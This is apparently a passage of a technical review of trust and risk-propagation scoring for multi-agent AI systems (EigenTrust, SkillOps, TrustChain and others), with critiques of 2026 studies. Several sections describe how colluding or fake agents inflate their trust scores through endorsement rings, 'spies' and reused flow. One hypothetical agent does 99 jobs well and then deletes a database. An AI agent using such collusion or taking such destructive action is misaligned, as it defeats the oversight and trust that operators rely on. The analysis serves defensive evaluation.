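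Singh and Pawar then added an automatic check after each of the first three agents, which compared numbers with reference values. The checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Multiplying the three miss rates suggests that 10.6% of errors should survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers whose format had changed. The checks also caught many of the same errors. Independent checks would together have caught 89%, but these caught 76.9%, hardly more than the first check alone. Using powers of a single attenuation factor assumes that each step has an independent chance to catch the error, which was not true of these checks.

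The rates can differ even among agents that run on the same model. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how strongly three DeepSeek agents adopted each other's preferences for certain ways of reasoning when they judged each other's work. The coefficients ranged from 0.157 to 0.352. Because they measure the spread of preferences rather than errors, they cannot serve as weights in a risk model, but they are further evidence against using one factor for all edges.

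An agent can also catch an error without correcting it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested five older models on mathematics and science questions. In debates, agents changed their answers in 1.3% to 21% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, and 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 changed its answer most often on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where about one in six changes led to a correct answer. Counting the other five in six changes as catches makes the attenuation far too strong, because the next agent still receives a wrong answer.

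Even a well-measured catch rate should be counted only once. The weight of 0.6 from coder to reviewer already means that the reviewer stops 40% of the harm. If the analyst also multiplies by a factor of 0.85 because reviewers catch errors, the weight becomes 0.51, as if the reviewer stopped 49%. Using a factor of 0.6 to represent the same 40% would lower the weight to 0.36, as if the code went through two independent reviews. Error-catching can justify a factor only if the weights describe how much harm would pass without any checking.

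Some systems estimate a separate weight for each message. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, in which each agent reports how likely it is to accept each message it receives. The weight shrinks when the agent rejects or corrects an error, so adding an attenuation factor would count the rejection or correction twice.

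The IE-Prop method reads both agents' outputs and learns how the exchange affects the receiver's risk when the sender is correct and when it is wrong. Either effect can lower that risk, so the method can represent a receiver that does better because of what it read, whereas an attenuation factor can only reduce the inherited risk. In tests with four small agents, IE-Prop raised the AUROC for the last agent by about 5 percentage points on average over an established baseline. It requires a finished run and an acyclic graph. If the agents worked in a loop, unrolling the finished run can make the graph acyclic.

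### Averaging with the worst input

The SkillOps rule for agent skills, published in May 2026, has a constant α that looks like either kind of damping. The rule weights the highest score among a skill's inputs by α and the skill's own score by 1 − α. α changes the final answer because the skill's own score stays the same in every round, unlike the previous estimate in relaxation.

The rule converges for any α below 1, with or without cycles. Song and colleagues cite Banach's fixed-point theorem, and the argument is short:

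1. Take two sets of scores that differ by at most D for any skill.
2. The highest input score of a skill then also differs by at most D, because no input can differ by more.
3. The skill's own score is the same in both calculations, so after one update the results differ by at most αD.

Repeated updates therefore shrink any difference between starting scores toward zero, so all starting scores lead to the same fixed point. With α = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the difference to less than a thousandth of its original size. The rule needs no condition on the spectral radius because it takes the maximum of the inputs instead of their sum, so risky inputs cannot add up. No score can end up above the highest own score in the library.

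But scores that converge can still be unreasonable. Suppose a skill has an own score of 0.8, all its inputs have a score of zero, and α is 0.5. The rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The sound inputs halve the skill's score, although they cannot repair a defect in the skill itself. With α = 0.8, the score would be only 0.16.

A cycle raises the score again because part of the skill's own risk comes back to it. If the skill's only input is a second skill with an own score of zero, and the second skill uses the first one's output in turn, the first skill's score settles at 0.53, still well below 0.8, and the second's settles at 0.27.

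*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) avoids this problem with a different rule. The rule combines a skill's own trust score with the lowest score among its direct and indirect dependencies, and the result can never exceed either one. A skill with a trust score of 0.2 keeps that score if all its dependencies have perfect scores, and otherwise gets a lower one. The paper defines the rule for acyclic graphs.

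A small change would fix the SkillOps rule and still allow cycles:

rᵢ = max(bᵢ, α maxⱼ rⱼ)

The skill in the example then keeps its score of 0.8, and the second skill in the cycle gets 0.4. The proof of convergence still works. A skill's own risk cannot raise its score by going around a cycle, because it comes back smaller than it started.

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) applies a similar idea to trust in tools. When a tool loses trust, the tools that depend on it directly get half the penalty, those two steps away a quarter, and those three steps away an eighth. Only the shortest path counts, so a cycle cannot add to the penalty. For a single fault, the shortest-path rule alone prevents unlimited loss of trust across the network, although the paper credits the shrinking penalties. Even with a factor of 1, no tool would receive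 more than the original penalty.

### What the SkillOps experiments tested

Song and colleagues tested their rule on 185 simulated household tasks. Adding risk propagation raised the success rate from 79.5% to 80.0% with a library of 1,000 skills, and from 80.5% to 81.1% with 2,000 skills. Each gain is one additional task. The results were identical for all three random seeds, so the repetitions provide little evidence about whether the gain would hold on other tasks.

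The paper's appendix describes these gains as modest but consistent support for risk propagation. But its limitations section states that propagation does not improve task success in the current setup, because the planner does not yet consider the automatic checks when it selects skills. The second interpretation fits the design better. The full maintenance procedure also adds a check to every skill that lacks one, whatever its risk score, so the propagated score makes no difference to those skills.

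The experiments do not show whether the scores identify the right skills. Song and colleagues do not report the value of α they used, compare different values, or compare libraries with and without cycles. They had deliberately damaged half of the skills in the larger libraries, so they could have tested the scores directly by counting how often the skills downstream of a damaged one failed and checking whether the propagated scores predicted those failures better than the skills' own scores did.

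## How do trust scores treat agents that vouch for one another?

Developers don't add review loops to raise a coder's risk figure, but cycles of endorsements may well be created to raise trust scores. In an open marketplace, one owner can register many agents and have them recommend one another. A trust-scoring method therefore has to converge on cyclic graphs and also limit how much a closed ring of agents can raise its own scores.

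As before, trust edges run from an agent to the agents it trusts.

### PageRank and EigenTrust

PageRank, the method behind Google's original web search, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that score highly themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, adapted the idea to file-sharing networks, where malicious users were spreading fake files. The steps would be the same for AI agents:

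1. Each agent rates the others. In EigenTrust, a rating is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones, and a negative result counts as zero.
2. The program normalizes the ratings by dividing each agent's outgoing ratings by their sum. Without this step, an agent could gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. Each agent passes on all its trust in these proportions, and its new score is the trust it receives.
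4. The program mixes in a fixed starting distribution, then returns to step 3 until the scores settle.

The last two steps together are:

tᵢ = (1 − a) × Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a pᵢ

Here tᵢ is agent i's score, cⱼᵢ is the share of its trust that agent j gives to agent i, and pᵢ is agent i's part of the starting distribution. The constant a is typically 0.15, so 85% of the trust follows the ratings in each round. PageRank divides the starting distribution equally among all pages. EigenTrust gives it only to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. These pre-trusted peers also receive the trust of any peer that has no positive rating for anyone.

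Mixing guarantees a unique answer for the same reason as in the SkillOps rule. Step 3 only moves trust around, and mixing then shrinks the total difference between any two sets of scores by at least 15%. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes at most about 14 rounds. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than 10 rounds.

### A ring of two agents

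Suppose an operator has vetted a planner, which gives all its trust to a coder. The coder gives 90% of its trust to the planner and 10% to an agent X. X and a fourth agent, Y, have the same owner and trust only each other.

| Agent | No mixing | PageRank | EigenTrust (planner pre-trusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0.189 | 0.429 |
| Coder | 0 | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| X | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.112 |
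| Y | 0.500 | 0.302 | 0.095 |

Without mixing, trust that enters the ring never leaves, so X and Y eventually have all of it. The first column assumes all four agents start with equal trust. If the planner starts with all the trust, the scores never settle, because X and Y end up passing all of it back and forth each round.

With mixing, the ring loses 15% of its trust every round. Its total settles at:

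ring's total = its part of the starting distribution + 5.67 × trust from outsiders

The factor 5.67 is 0.85 / 0.15. Under EigenTrust, the ring has no share of the starting distribution and receives 0.1 × 0.365 = 0.0365 from the coder, which is multiplied by this factor to give a total of 0.207. If the coder withdrew its endorsement, X and Y would both score zero. Under PageRank, they would still have half of all trust because they are half of the agents, and the owner could increase that share by registering more agents.

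Agents in a ring still gain by vouching for each other under EigenTrust. X would score 0.038 if it trusted the planner instead of Y, and trusting only Y triples that score. Y scores 0.095 with no ratings from outside the ring. But the ring's total stays at 0.207 however many agents join, so new members only split the same amount into smaller shares.

### What normalization discards

Kamvar and colleagues point out that normalization loses two kinds of information. If a peer gives two others equal shares, those two may both be excellent or both mediocre. A share of zero can mean that the peer never dealt with the other or that it had a bad experience.

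*Risk Inheritance Algorithms* shows how much this matters for AI agents. The page adapts PageRank to trust between components, with a fixed score of 1 for each principal (a person or component at the top of the chain of delegation). Its program calculates the score of every other component as follows:

score of i = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σⱼ (score of j × wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ)

Here w is a trust level between 0 and 1, and the division is the normalization. The formula gives these scores:

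| Situation | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| A principal trusts only this agent, at 0.1 | 1.00 |
| A principal trusts ten agents, including this one, at 0.9 each | 0.235 |
| This agent and another trust only each other | 1.00 |
| Two principals each trust only this agent, at any level above 0 | 1.85 |
| Nobody trusts this agent | 0.15 |

In the first case, the formula divides 0.1 by itself, so the result no longer reflects the principal's low trust in the agent. The ten agents in the second case each score less than a quarter as much as that agent, although the principal trusts each of them nine times as much. The closed ring scores as high as a principal because the formula gives every component 0.15 to start with, and the ring's members keep passing it to one another.

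These scores can rank agents but cannot serve as failure probabilities. Subtracting them from 1 would give a failure probability of zero for the barely trusted agent and −0.85 for the agent with two principals. A rule such as "use only agents above 0.8" also has no fixed meaning, because an agent's score can fall when a principal starts to trust someone else as well. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, note that most reputation systems of this kind provide only a ranking, without absolute values.

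Even the ranking may be a poor measure of quality. In a simulation by Kamvar and colleagues with 20 honest peers, each peer downloaded from the most trusted peer available. Popular peers earned more good ratings and so became more popular, and a different peer ranked highest in each run. Choosing peers at random, with probability proportional to their trust, spread the downloads much more evenly.

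### Rings, camouflage and spies

Kamvar and colleagues also tested EigenTrust against malicious peers that endorsed one another in a ring and offered only fake files. When the ring made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake without trust scores and about 10% with them. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest peers, which served a fake file 5% of the time. The pre-trusted peers were essential, because without them the ring raised its members' scores considerably.

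Other strategies worked better for the attackers. When malicious peers offered genuine files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. In another strategy, "spies" offered only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to peers that offered only fakes. Attackers needed about 400 genuine uploads to achieve 5,000 fake downloads this way, compared with more than 1,000 when every malicious peer mixed genuine and fake files.

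Spies succeed because an agent's score depends on the ratings it receives, and endorsing a bad agent has almost no effect on that score. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) proposes RepuLink, a system in which bad ratings for an agent also lower the scores of those who endorsed it, then of those who endorsed the endorsers, with a smaller effect at each step. Good ratings raise endorsers' scores in the same way. In a small simulation, two agents had the same record of 60% positive ratings, but the one that endorsed a well-behaved agent ended with a score of about 0.87, while the one that endorsed a misbehaving agent ended with about 0.60.

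Wu and Konstantinidis compared the methods on ratings from two Bitcoin trading platforms. Even without the endorsement data, RepuLink ranked a reputable user above a disreputable one 83% and 84% of the time. The figures were 74% on both platforms for PageRank, and 75% and 67% for EigenTrust. The researchers defined good and bad reputations by the ratings themselves, so the test doesn't show how well any of the scores predict fraud. RepuLink's reward may also help rings, because the formula adds up all positive ratings regardless of who gave them. Two agents could endorse each other, exchange good ratings and both collect the reward.

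Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends a virus with every hundredth file. After 100 files, that peer would have a rating of 98, which is 99 good files minus one virus. A coding agent that does 99 routine jobs well and deletes a database on the hundredth would get the same rating.

### The Agent Quality Graph

Several designs from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. Two are internet-drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An individual's internet-draft is not a standard. Drafts are valid for at most six months and, according to their cover text, should be cited only as work in progress.

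*Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) proposes ranking agents by who delegates tasks to them. It is a draft from May that expires on November 2. A successful task adds 1 to the weight of the edge from the delegating agent to the agent that does the work, and a partial success adds 0.5. A timeout subtracts 0.2, and a failure subtracts 0.5. A task's effect halves every 90 days. A version of PageRank with a damping factor of 0.85 then computes the scores.

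The weights depend on both an agent's success rate and the number of tasks it has attempted. For tasks of the same age, an agent with 20 successes in 20 attempts gets a weight of 20, and so does an agent with 40 successes in 80 attempts. An agent that fails 60% of its tasks still gains trust, on average, with each task.

The program then rescales the raw scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If three agents have raw scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the middle one gets a published score of 0.5. If the best agent's raw score then rises to 0.12 and the other two stay the same, the middle agent's published score drops to 0.1. If every agent became less reliable to the same degree, the published scores might not change.

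To defend against rings, the draft withholds an agent's published score until it has at least ten delegation records, and a new agent also needs delegations from established agents. The second condition matters more because a ring can easily produce ten records. The draft also discounts the edges among agents that delegate only to one another and report only good outcomes, but it gives no formula for this. If the program applied the discount before normalizing, it would have no effect, because all of a ring member's outgoing weights would shrink by the same factor and dividing by their sum would restore the original shares. A ring might also escape the discount by reporting an occasional failure. Hori reports no tests of these defenses.

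### TrustFlow

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, March 2026) gives each agent a list of numbers representing its reputation in different subjects. An edge passes on reputation according to the topic of the interaction, so a medical agent's endorsement of a lawyer should count for little in medicine. The factor is again 0.85.

Seliuchenko proves that the scores converge to a single answer, assuming no transfer rule can enlarge the difference between two reputations. One of the five rules breaks this assumption because it scales the sender's whole reputation by how well that reputation matches the topic, which can enlarge a small difference by up to about 15%. The scores still converge because 0.85 × 1.15 is about 0.98, which is below 1, but the guaranteed speed of convergence is much lower than the paper states.

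The tests used 50 artificial agents in eight fields and ten search queries. The measure was the share of the top five results whose field matched the query:

| Attack | Matching results | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | |
| Two finance agents boost each other and send many requests to popular agents | 78% | 0 |
| Two medical agents do the same within medicine | 74% | −4 |
| An agent passes reputation through a clean intermediary | 78% | 0 |
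| Five finance agents form a closed ring | 80% | +2 |

With ten queries and five results each, a single result accounts for two percentage points. The measure is also a poor test of whether an attack succeeded. A malicious finance agent counts as a correct result for a finance query, so the ranking would get a perfect score even if a ring of such agents took all five places. Better evidence is that two malicious agents with 148 outgoing edges between them ranked only 39th and 42nd out of 50.

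Seliuchenko argues that the factor keeps a ring of five agents under control because trust shrinks to 44% of its value on each trip around the ring. The shrinkage does limit the gain, but repeated trips still multiply trust by 1 / (1 − 0.44), or about 1.8, if the ring keeps all the trust it receives and the topics match. For a ring of two, the multiple is 3.6.

### TrustChain

*Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), an individual draft from June, uses a different method. When two agents interact, each signs half of a shared record, and each half adds 0.5 to the weight of the edge from its signer to the other agent. The method treats these edges as pipes with limited capacity and calculates how much could flow to an agent from a set of trusted "seed" agents. Endorsements within a ring of agents that vouch for one another cannot bring in any flow, so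 a ring with no connection to the seeds scores zero.

The score of an agent with an intact record is:

score = (flow / total capacity out of the seeds) / 3 × min(number of partners / 5, 1)

In the draft's example, Alice is a seed and has two interactions with Bob, who has one with Carol. Bob scores 0.133 and Carol 0.033. Now suppose Carol registers five fake agents, has one interaction with each, and lets them interact with one another:

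| Agent | Share of flow | Partners | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1.0 | 2 | 0.133 |
| Carol, before | 0.5 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Carol, after | 0.5 | 6 | 0.167 |
| Each fake agent | 0.5 | 5 | 0.167 |

Carol's score rises fivefold, and all five fakes outrank Bob, the only agent that has dealt with the seed. Iftode states that the colluding agents' flow into a group of fakes limits the group's total trust. But the program calculates the flow to each agent separately, so every fake can reuse the same capacity. The limit therefore applies to each fake individually, and the group's total trust grows with the number of fakes.

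Carol may not need Bob's approval. If she hires Bob for a small job, Bob's half of the record creates an edge from Bob to Carol, with the same weight whether the job went well or badly.

These scores are no closer to probabilities than PageRank's are. The formula caps the score of every agent other than a seed at one third, however good its record. Delegation instead splits an agent's score among its delegates. If Alice has a score of 1 and appoints Bob and Carol, each gets one half. If she then dismisses Bob, Carol's score doubles to 1, although nothing about Carol has changed.

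Two versions of the software pass more than 900 tests of whether the programs calculate correctly and work together, but these tests don't check whether the scores predict behavior. Iftode mentions an evaluation on a multi-agent benchmark but gives no results.

### Stopping before the scores converge

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, a method that looks for fake accounts in a social network where every friendship is mutual. SybilRank starts by placing all the trust on a few accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The method works only if it stops early, so it runs for about log n rounds on a network of n accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

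The method assumes that fake accounts have few friendships with real people, so trust reaches them slowly. After enough rounds, though, trust settles at a fixed point where each account's share depends only on how many friends it has. In one example, the program places 648 units of trust on two of five real accounts. After four rounds, the four fake accounts together have only 98 units, and each has less trust per friend than any real account. After more than 50 rounds, all nine accounts have 27 units per friend, so the ranking no longer separates real accounts from fake ones. The useful ranking therefore comes from the early rounds, whereas stopping early when calculating expected harm left out risk that belonged in the answer.

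Early stopping would not help EigenTrust, because it returns some trust to the pre-trusted accounts in each round and so converges within a few rounds. Returning trust this way also favors fake accounts close to the pre-trusted ones. In simulations, EigenTrust's error rates were at least 20% higher than SybilRank's in most attacks. Adding friendships among the fake accounts made EigenTrust worse and SybilRank better, because SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of friends.

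Cao and colleagues also ran SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Staff inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. Samples from the lowest 200,000 suggested that about 90% were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users had reported. Further up the ranking, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then 10%. Fakes with many real friends can rank high, and Tuenti did not disclose how many fakes SybilRank missed.

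Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, a later system that also predicts which users are likely to befriend fake accounts. In another deployment at Tuenti, it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. A tenfold gain is possible only where SybilRank's precision was 10% or less, so it cannot apply to accounts like those at the bottom of the earlier ranking, where SybilRank's precision was higher.

SybilRank's assumption that fake accounts have few links to real ones may not hold for AI agents. People hesitate to befriend strangers, but a commercial agent may accept jobs from anyone who pays. If each job counted as a mutual link, a fake agent could buy as many links to reputable agents as it could afford.

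### Keeping only the best path

The methods above give an agent the same scores no matter who is asking. In *Trust Management for the Semantic Web*, Richardson, Agrawal and Domingos (2003) reject such global scores because trust is subjective. Each user can instead calculate personal scores for others from the trust levels along the paths that lead to them.

One rule multiplies the trust levels along each path and keeps only the highest result. Suppose a planner trusts a coder at 0.9, the coder trusts X at 0.2, and X and Y trust each other at 1. The planner's trust in both X and Y is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Going around the loop between X and Y again multiplies the result by 1, so it stays the same. If either trusted the other less, the longer path would give a lower result and the rule would ignore it. *Trust Management for the Semantic Web* calls such rules cycle-indifferent. A rule that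 takes the lowest trust level along each path, instead of the product, has the same property if each user keeps only the best path.

The best path never needs to visit an agent twice, so repeated updates find it in at most n − 1 rounds for n agents. But every agent's score except the planner's must start at zero. If X and Y both started at 1, their trust in each other would keep their scores there, even if the coder withdrew its endorsement.

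The best-path rule needs no normalization, so a principal's trust of 0.1 in its only agent stays at 0.1. It also ignores corroboration, because five independent recommendations count no more than the best one. Its main weakness is that it limits each fake agent's score but not the number of fakes. If X fully trusts a hundred new agents, each of them also gets 0.18, whereas under EigenTrust the whole ring would still share one fixed total. An operator who accepts any agent above 0.15 would also need to limit how many agents a single endorsement can bring in.

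## Do multi-agent AI systems behave as these models predict?

All the weights in the coding assistant example are invented, but five studies from 2026 measured how errors, preferences or other changes spread in real multi-agent systems. Several compared the results with a spectral radius. The five studies go beyond the HalluProp tests, which mainly checked rankings.

### Following a codeword through five agents

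Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a single false claim. Agent i repeats the claim with probability sᵢ, which changes every round:

new sᵢ = (1 − δ) sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ)]

The product runs over the agents that i reads. β is the transmission weight, the same for every edge, and δ is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent drops the claim from one round to the next. The term in square brackets is a noisy-OR with each agent's own risk set to zero, because no agent invents the claim independently.

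When few agents repeat the claim, the bracketed term is close to β times the sum of the upstream probabilities. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA, where A has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere. The long-run growth factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A. It exceeds 1 if βρ(A) > δ, which is the paper's condition for amplification.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers planted a random codeword in a group of five agents and tracked which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each of four networks and chose the β and δ that best fit the average curve. The spectral radii in the table follow from each network's shape.

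| Network | β | δ | Spectral radius of A | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a hub and four others, linked both ways) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.00 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some random reverse edges | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the edges drawn | 0.82 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.98 |

The fitted curves typically differ from the observed ones by 3 to 7 percentage points. That is close, but each fit adjusts two parameters to match four data points.

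β is 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads one other, but 0.37 where each agent reads four. If β described how readily an agent picks up a codeword from another, it should be similar in every network. When all four upstream agents repeat the codeword, a β of 0.37 gives a 1 − 0.63⁴ = 84% chance of picking it up, not far from the 92% for the single upstream agent in the chain. One copy of the codeword apparently has most of the effect, and further copies add little. Noisy-OR treats each copy as an independent chance to pick up the codeword, so it can only fit both networks by changing β. An analyst who measured 0.92 in a chain and used it in a denser network would overestimate how fast the codeword spreads.

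The recovery rates are all close to zero, which the experiment's design made almost inevitable. The codeword has no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it. Once all five agents had the codeword, the researchers also counted them as having it in every remaining round, which hides any later recovery. The fitted δ is therefore weak evidence of how often agents correct a false claim.

When δ is zero, any network with a cycle meets the amplification condition, however small β is. The ratio βρ(A)/δ is unusable in this case, so Xie and colleagues instead report the difference βρ(A) − δ for six configurations of two agent frameworks, with and without a layer that checks claims before agents pass them on. The difference was positive in all six, although the final share of agents with the planted error ranged from 4% to 80%. In the main tests, the checking layer kept the final output free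 of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked.

The size of the difference was more useful than its sign. It was 0.07 in the configuration that ended at 4% and 0.65 in the one that ended at 80%. But the researchers fitted β to the same runs, so this describes what happened rather than predicting it. They call the indicator a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

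### Wide spread at a spectral radius of zero

The one-way chain has no back edges, so its spectral radius is 0 and it doesn't meet the condition. The codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

The condition is about the long run. In the chain, the first agent will eventually drop the codeword, and no other agent can give it back. The second agent will then drop it too, and so on. But with δ = 0.005, an agent keeps the codeword for 200 rounds on average. The experiment lasted five rounds, and the codeword needs only four handoffs to reach every agent.

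The update rule itself works well for the chain. If the first agent starts at 1 and the others at 0, four updates with the fitted values give a final share of 93%. Reducing the rule to its spectral radius loses this information, because the spectral radius is 0 in every acyclic graph.

A more realistic test gave similar results. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions in six popular frameworks. In the four frameworks with two-way communication, all agents ended up repeating the notice or relying on it. The other two frameworks were pipelines in which work only moves forward. All four agents did so in one pipeline, and 89% did on average in the other.

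A network's spectral radius is also the same wherever an error starts, so it can't predict how the starting point affects the spread. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator spread to every agent. When the error was planted in a worker instead, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The eigenvector for the spectral radius does give the coordinator a higher value than a worker, but for a coordinator with three workers the ratio is only √3, or about 1.7, while the ratios between the measured infection rates were 10.3 and 6.3.

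### One disturbance or many fresh errors

The spectral radius describes what happens to a disturbance already in the system. It leaves out the new mistakes that components make along the way, which are the own risks b in the additive rule. Suppose twelve agents work in a row and each passes on all the risk it receives. The spectral radius is 0, whatever their own risks are. If only the first agent has an own risk, of one dollar, the last agent's total is one dollar. If all twelve have an own risk of one dollar, the last agent's total is 12 dollars.

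Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, ran into this difference in an experiment. Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had to update a number and two labels twelve times by fixed rules. The researchers compared three arrangements over 100 trials each:

- Chain: one agent performs each step and hands the result to the next.
- Star: four agents propose an answer at each step, and a judge decides.
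- Mesh: four agents propose an answer, read one another's proposals and revise, and a majority vote decides.

For each arrangement they calculated the matrix M = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹, the inverse from the additive rule with an attenuation factor of 0.9. P contains the edges, scaled so that each agent's weights add up to 1. The spectral radius of M is 1 for the chain and 10 for the star and the mesh, which would make the chain the most stable. But the chain had the largest cumulative error (the sum of the number's errors over the twelve steps), at 2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

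Parks and Alharthi attribute the reversal to new errors that agents add at each step. If each error is small and random, with a typical size of σ, the accumulated error after t steps is about σ√t, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Averaging k independent answers at each step divides this by √k. The star and mesh average four agents' answers per step, so the chain's error should be twice theirs. The measured ratios were 1.77 for the star and 1.69 for the mesh, though the mesh ratio is about two standard errors below 2.

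Fresh errors very likely matter here, but the details of the explanation don't fit the task. The chain's error averaged 175 per step, which is large given that the correct number cannot rise above about 116 under the task's rules unless it started higher. The rules multiply the number by 1.25 if one of the labels is A and by 0.75 if it is B, and the label should switch to B once the number reaches 70. An agent that writes the wrong label can therefore make an already large number grow further, which contradicts the assumption that errors don't amplify. The star and mesh also don't average answers. A judge that recalculates the answer, or a majority vote, can discard an answer that is far off.

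The researchers propose a corrected measure, which multiplies the spectral radius of M by a factor based on how many answers are combined at each step. They say this measure ranks the three arrangements correctly, but with their own radii it gives 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the other two, so the chain still looks safest. The ranking is correct only when the new factor is used without the spectral radius.

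The difference in spectral radius also comes from how the researchers drew the graphs. They drew the chain as twelve agents in a row, but the star and the mesh as small groups reused at every step. All the agents run on the same model and start each step with an empty context, so twelve agents in a row do exactly what one agent called twelve times would do. If we draw the chain as one agent called twelve times, it is a single component with an edge to itself, and the spectral radius of M is 10 instead of 1. If we unroll all three arrangements, none has a cycle, and the spectral radius of M is 1 for each. The spectral radius therefore cannot predict the system's errors, because it changes with the drawing even when the system stays the same.

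A second test in the same study comes closer to what a spectral radius describes. The researchers added 15 to the starting number and measured how far the final number moved. The average shift was 238 in the chain, 247 in the mesh and 444 in the star. The difference between the chain and the mesh could easily be due to chance. Because the agents sampled their answers at random, two runs with the same starting number would also have produced different final numbers, so the added 15 accounts for only part of each shift.

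### Growth where the model predicts decline

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, includes fresh errors in the model from the beginning. H lists the share of false claims in each agent's output, and it changes every round:

new H = PH + ε

P contains the probabilities that agents adopt one another's claims, and ε stands for new hallucinations. The equation is the additive rule, with ε as each agent's own risk. The paper's conclusion that hallucinations die out when the spectral radius of P is below 1 holds only if ε is zero. With a constant supply of new errors, H approaches the additive rule's fixed point, which can be higher than H's starting value.

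In the experiments, six agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Jamshidi repeated each configuration 100 times. One result is a "reproduction number", the average row sum of P, which equals the spectral radius if all row sums are the same. Another is the ratio of false claims in the last round to those in the first.

Some runs included a defense that gives less weight to unreliable agents and disconnects the worst ones. The table shows the results for three networks with planted false claims. The third column is the reproduction number raised to the fourth power, because there are four updates between the first and fifth rounds.

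| Network | Reproduction number | Expected ratio without new errors | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Ring, with defense | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.37 |
| Fully connected, with defense | 0.81 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Network with hubs | 1.21 | 2.14 | 1.45 |
| Network with hubs, with defense | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

In three of the six rows, the reproduction number is below 1 but false claims still increased. New errors can explain this. In the undefended ring, they would account for the increase if each later round added about a fifth as many new errors as there were false claims in round 1.

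In the two rows with a reproduction number above 1, the measured ratios are below the expected figure. New errors cannot explain this, because they would push the ratios above it. One possible reason is that H measures the *share* of false claims. An agent that adopts a false claim together with several true ones may not end up with a higher share than before, so adoption probabilities are probably the wrong numbers to put in P.

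The reproduction number puts the six rows in the right order except for one reversed pair, so it seems useful for comparing networks. But a value of 1 does not mark the border between growth and decline, and a team that accepted any system below 1 would have approved the undefended ring.

### A threshold that every cycle passes

Liu's measurements of how agents adopt one another's preferences raise a different problem. Liu classifies networks by the spectral radius of a matrix, where a value clearly above 1 means that preferences "cascade" through the network. The diagonal entries of the matrix are all 1, because each agent fully keeps its own preferences, and the other entries are the measured coefficients.

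Adding 1 to every diagonal entry adds exactly 1 to the spectral radius. The coefficients are never negative, so the radius is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 whenever there is a cycle of positive coefficients. If two agents influenced each other with coefficients of 0.001, the radius would be 1.001. The threshold therefore separates networks with a cycle from those without one, but it doesn't measure how strong the influences are.

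Liu concedes that the spectral radius cannot fall below 1 and suggests looking at the excess over 1 instead. That excess is 0.39 for three DeepSeek agents and 0.30 for a mixed group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If these were ordinary spectral radii, both groups would be well below the threshold. Which reading is right depends on how much of its old preferences an agent keeps each round. Setting the diagonal to 1 makes the same assumption as a recovery rate of zero in *From Spark to Fire*, and Liu chose this value and did not measure it.

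A control experiment shows that the threshold is easy to meet. Liu replaced the agents that judge the others' work with coin flips, which have no preferences to spread. The average coefficient was 0.169 for coin flips and 0.149 for real judges from the mixed group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.589). Another part of the paper gives 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for real judges, which is also not a significant difference. The coefficient measures how far an agent's preferences moved in any direction, so random drift always makes it positive.

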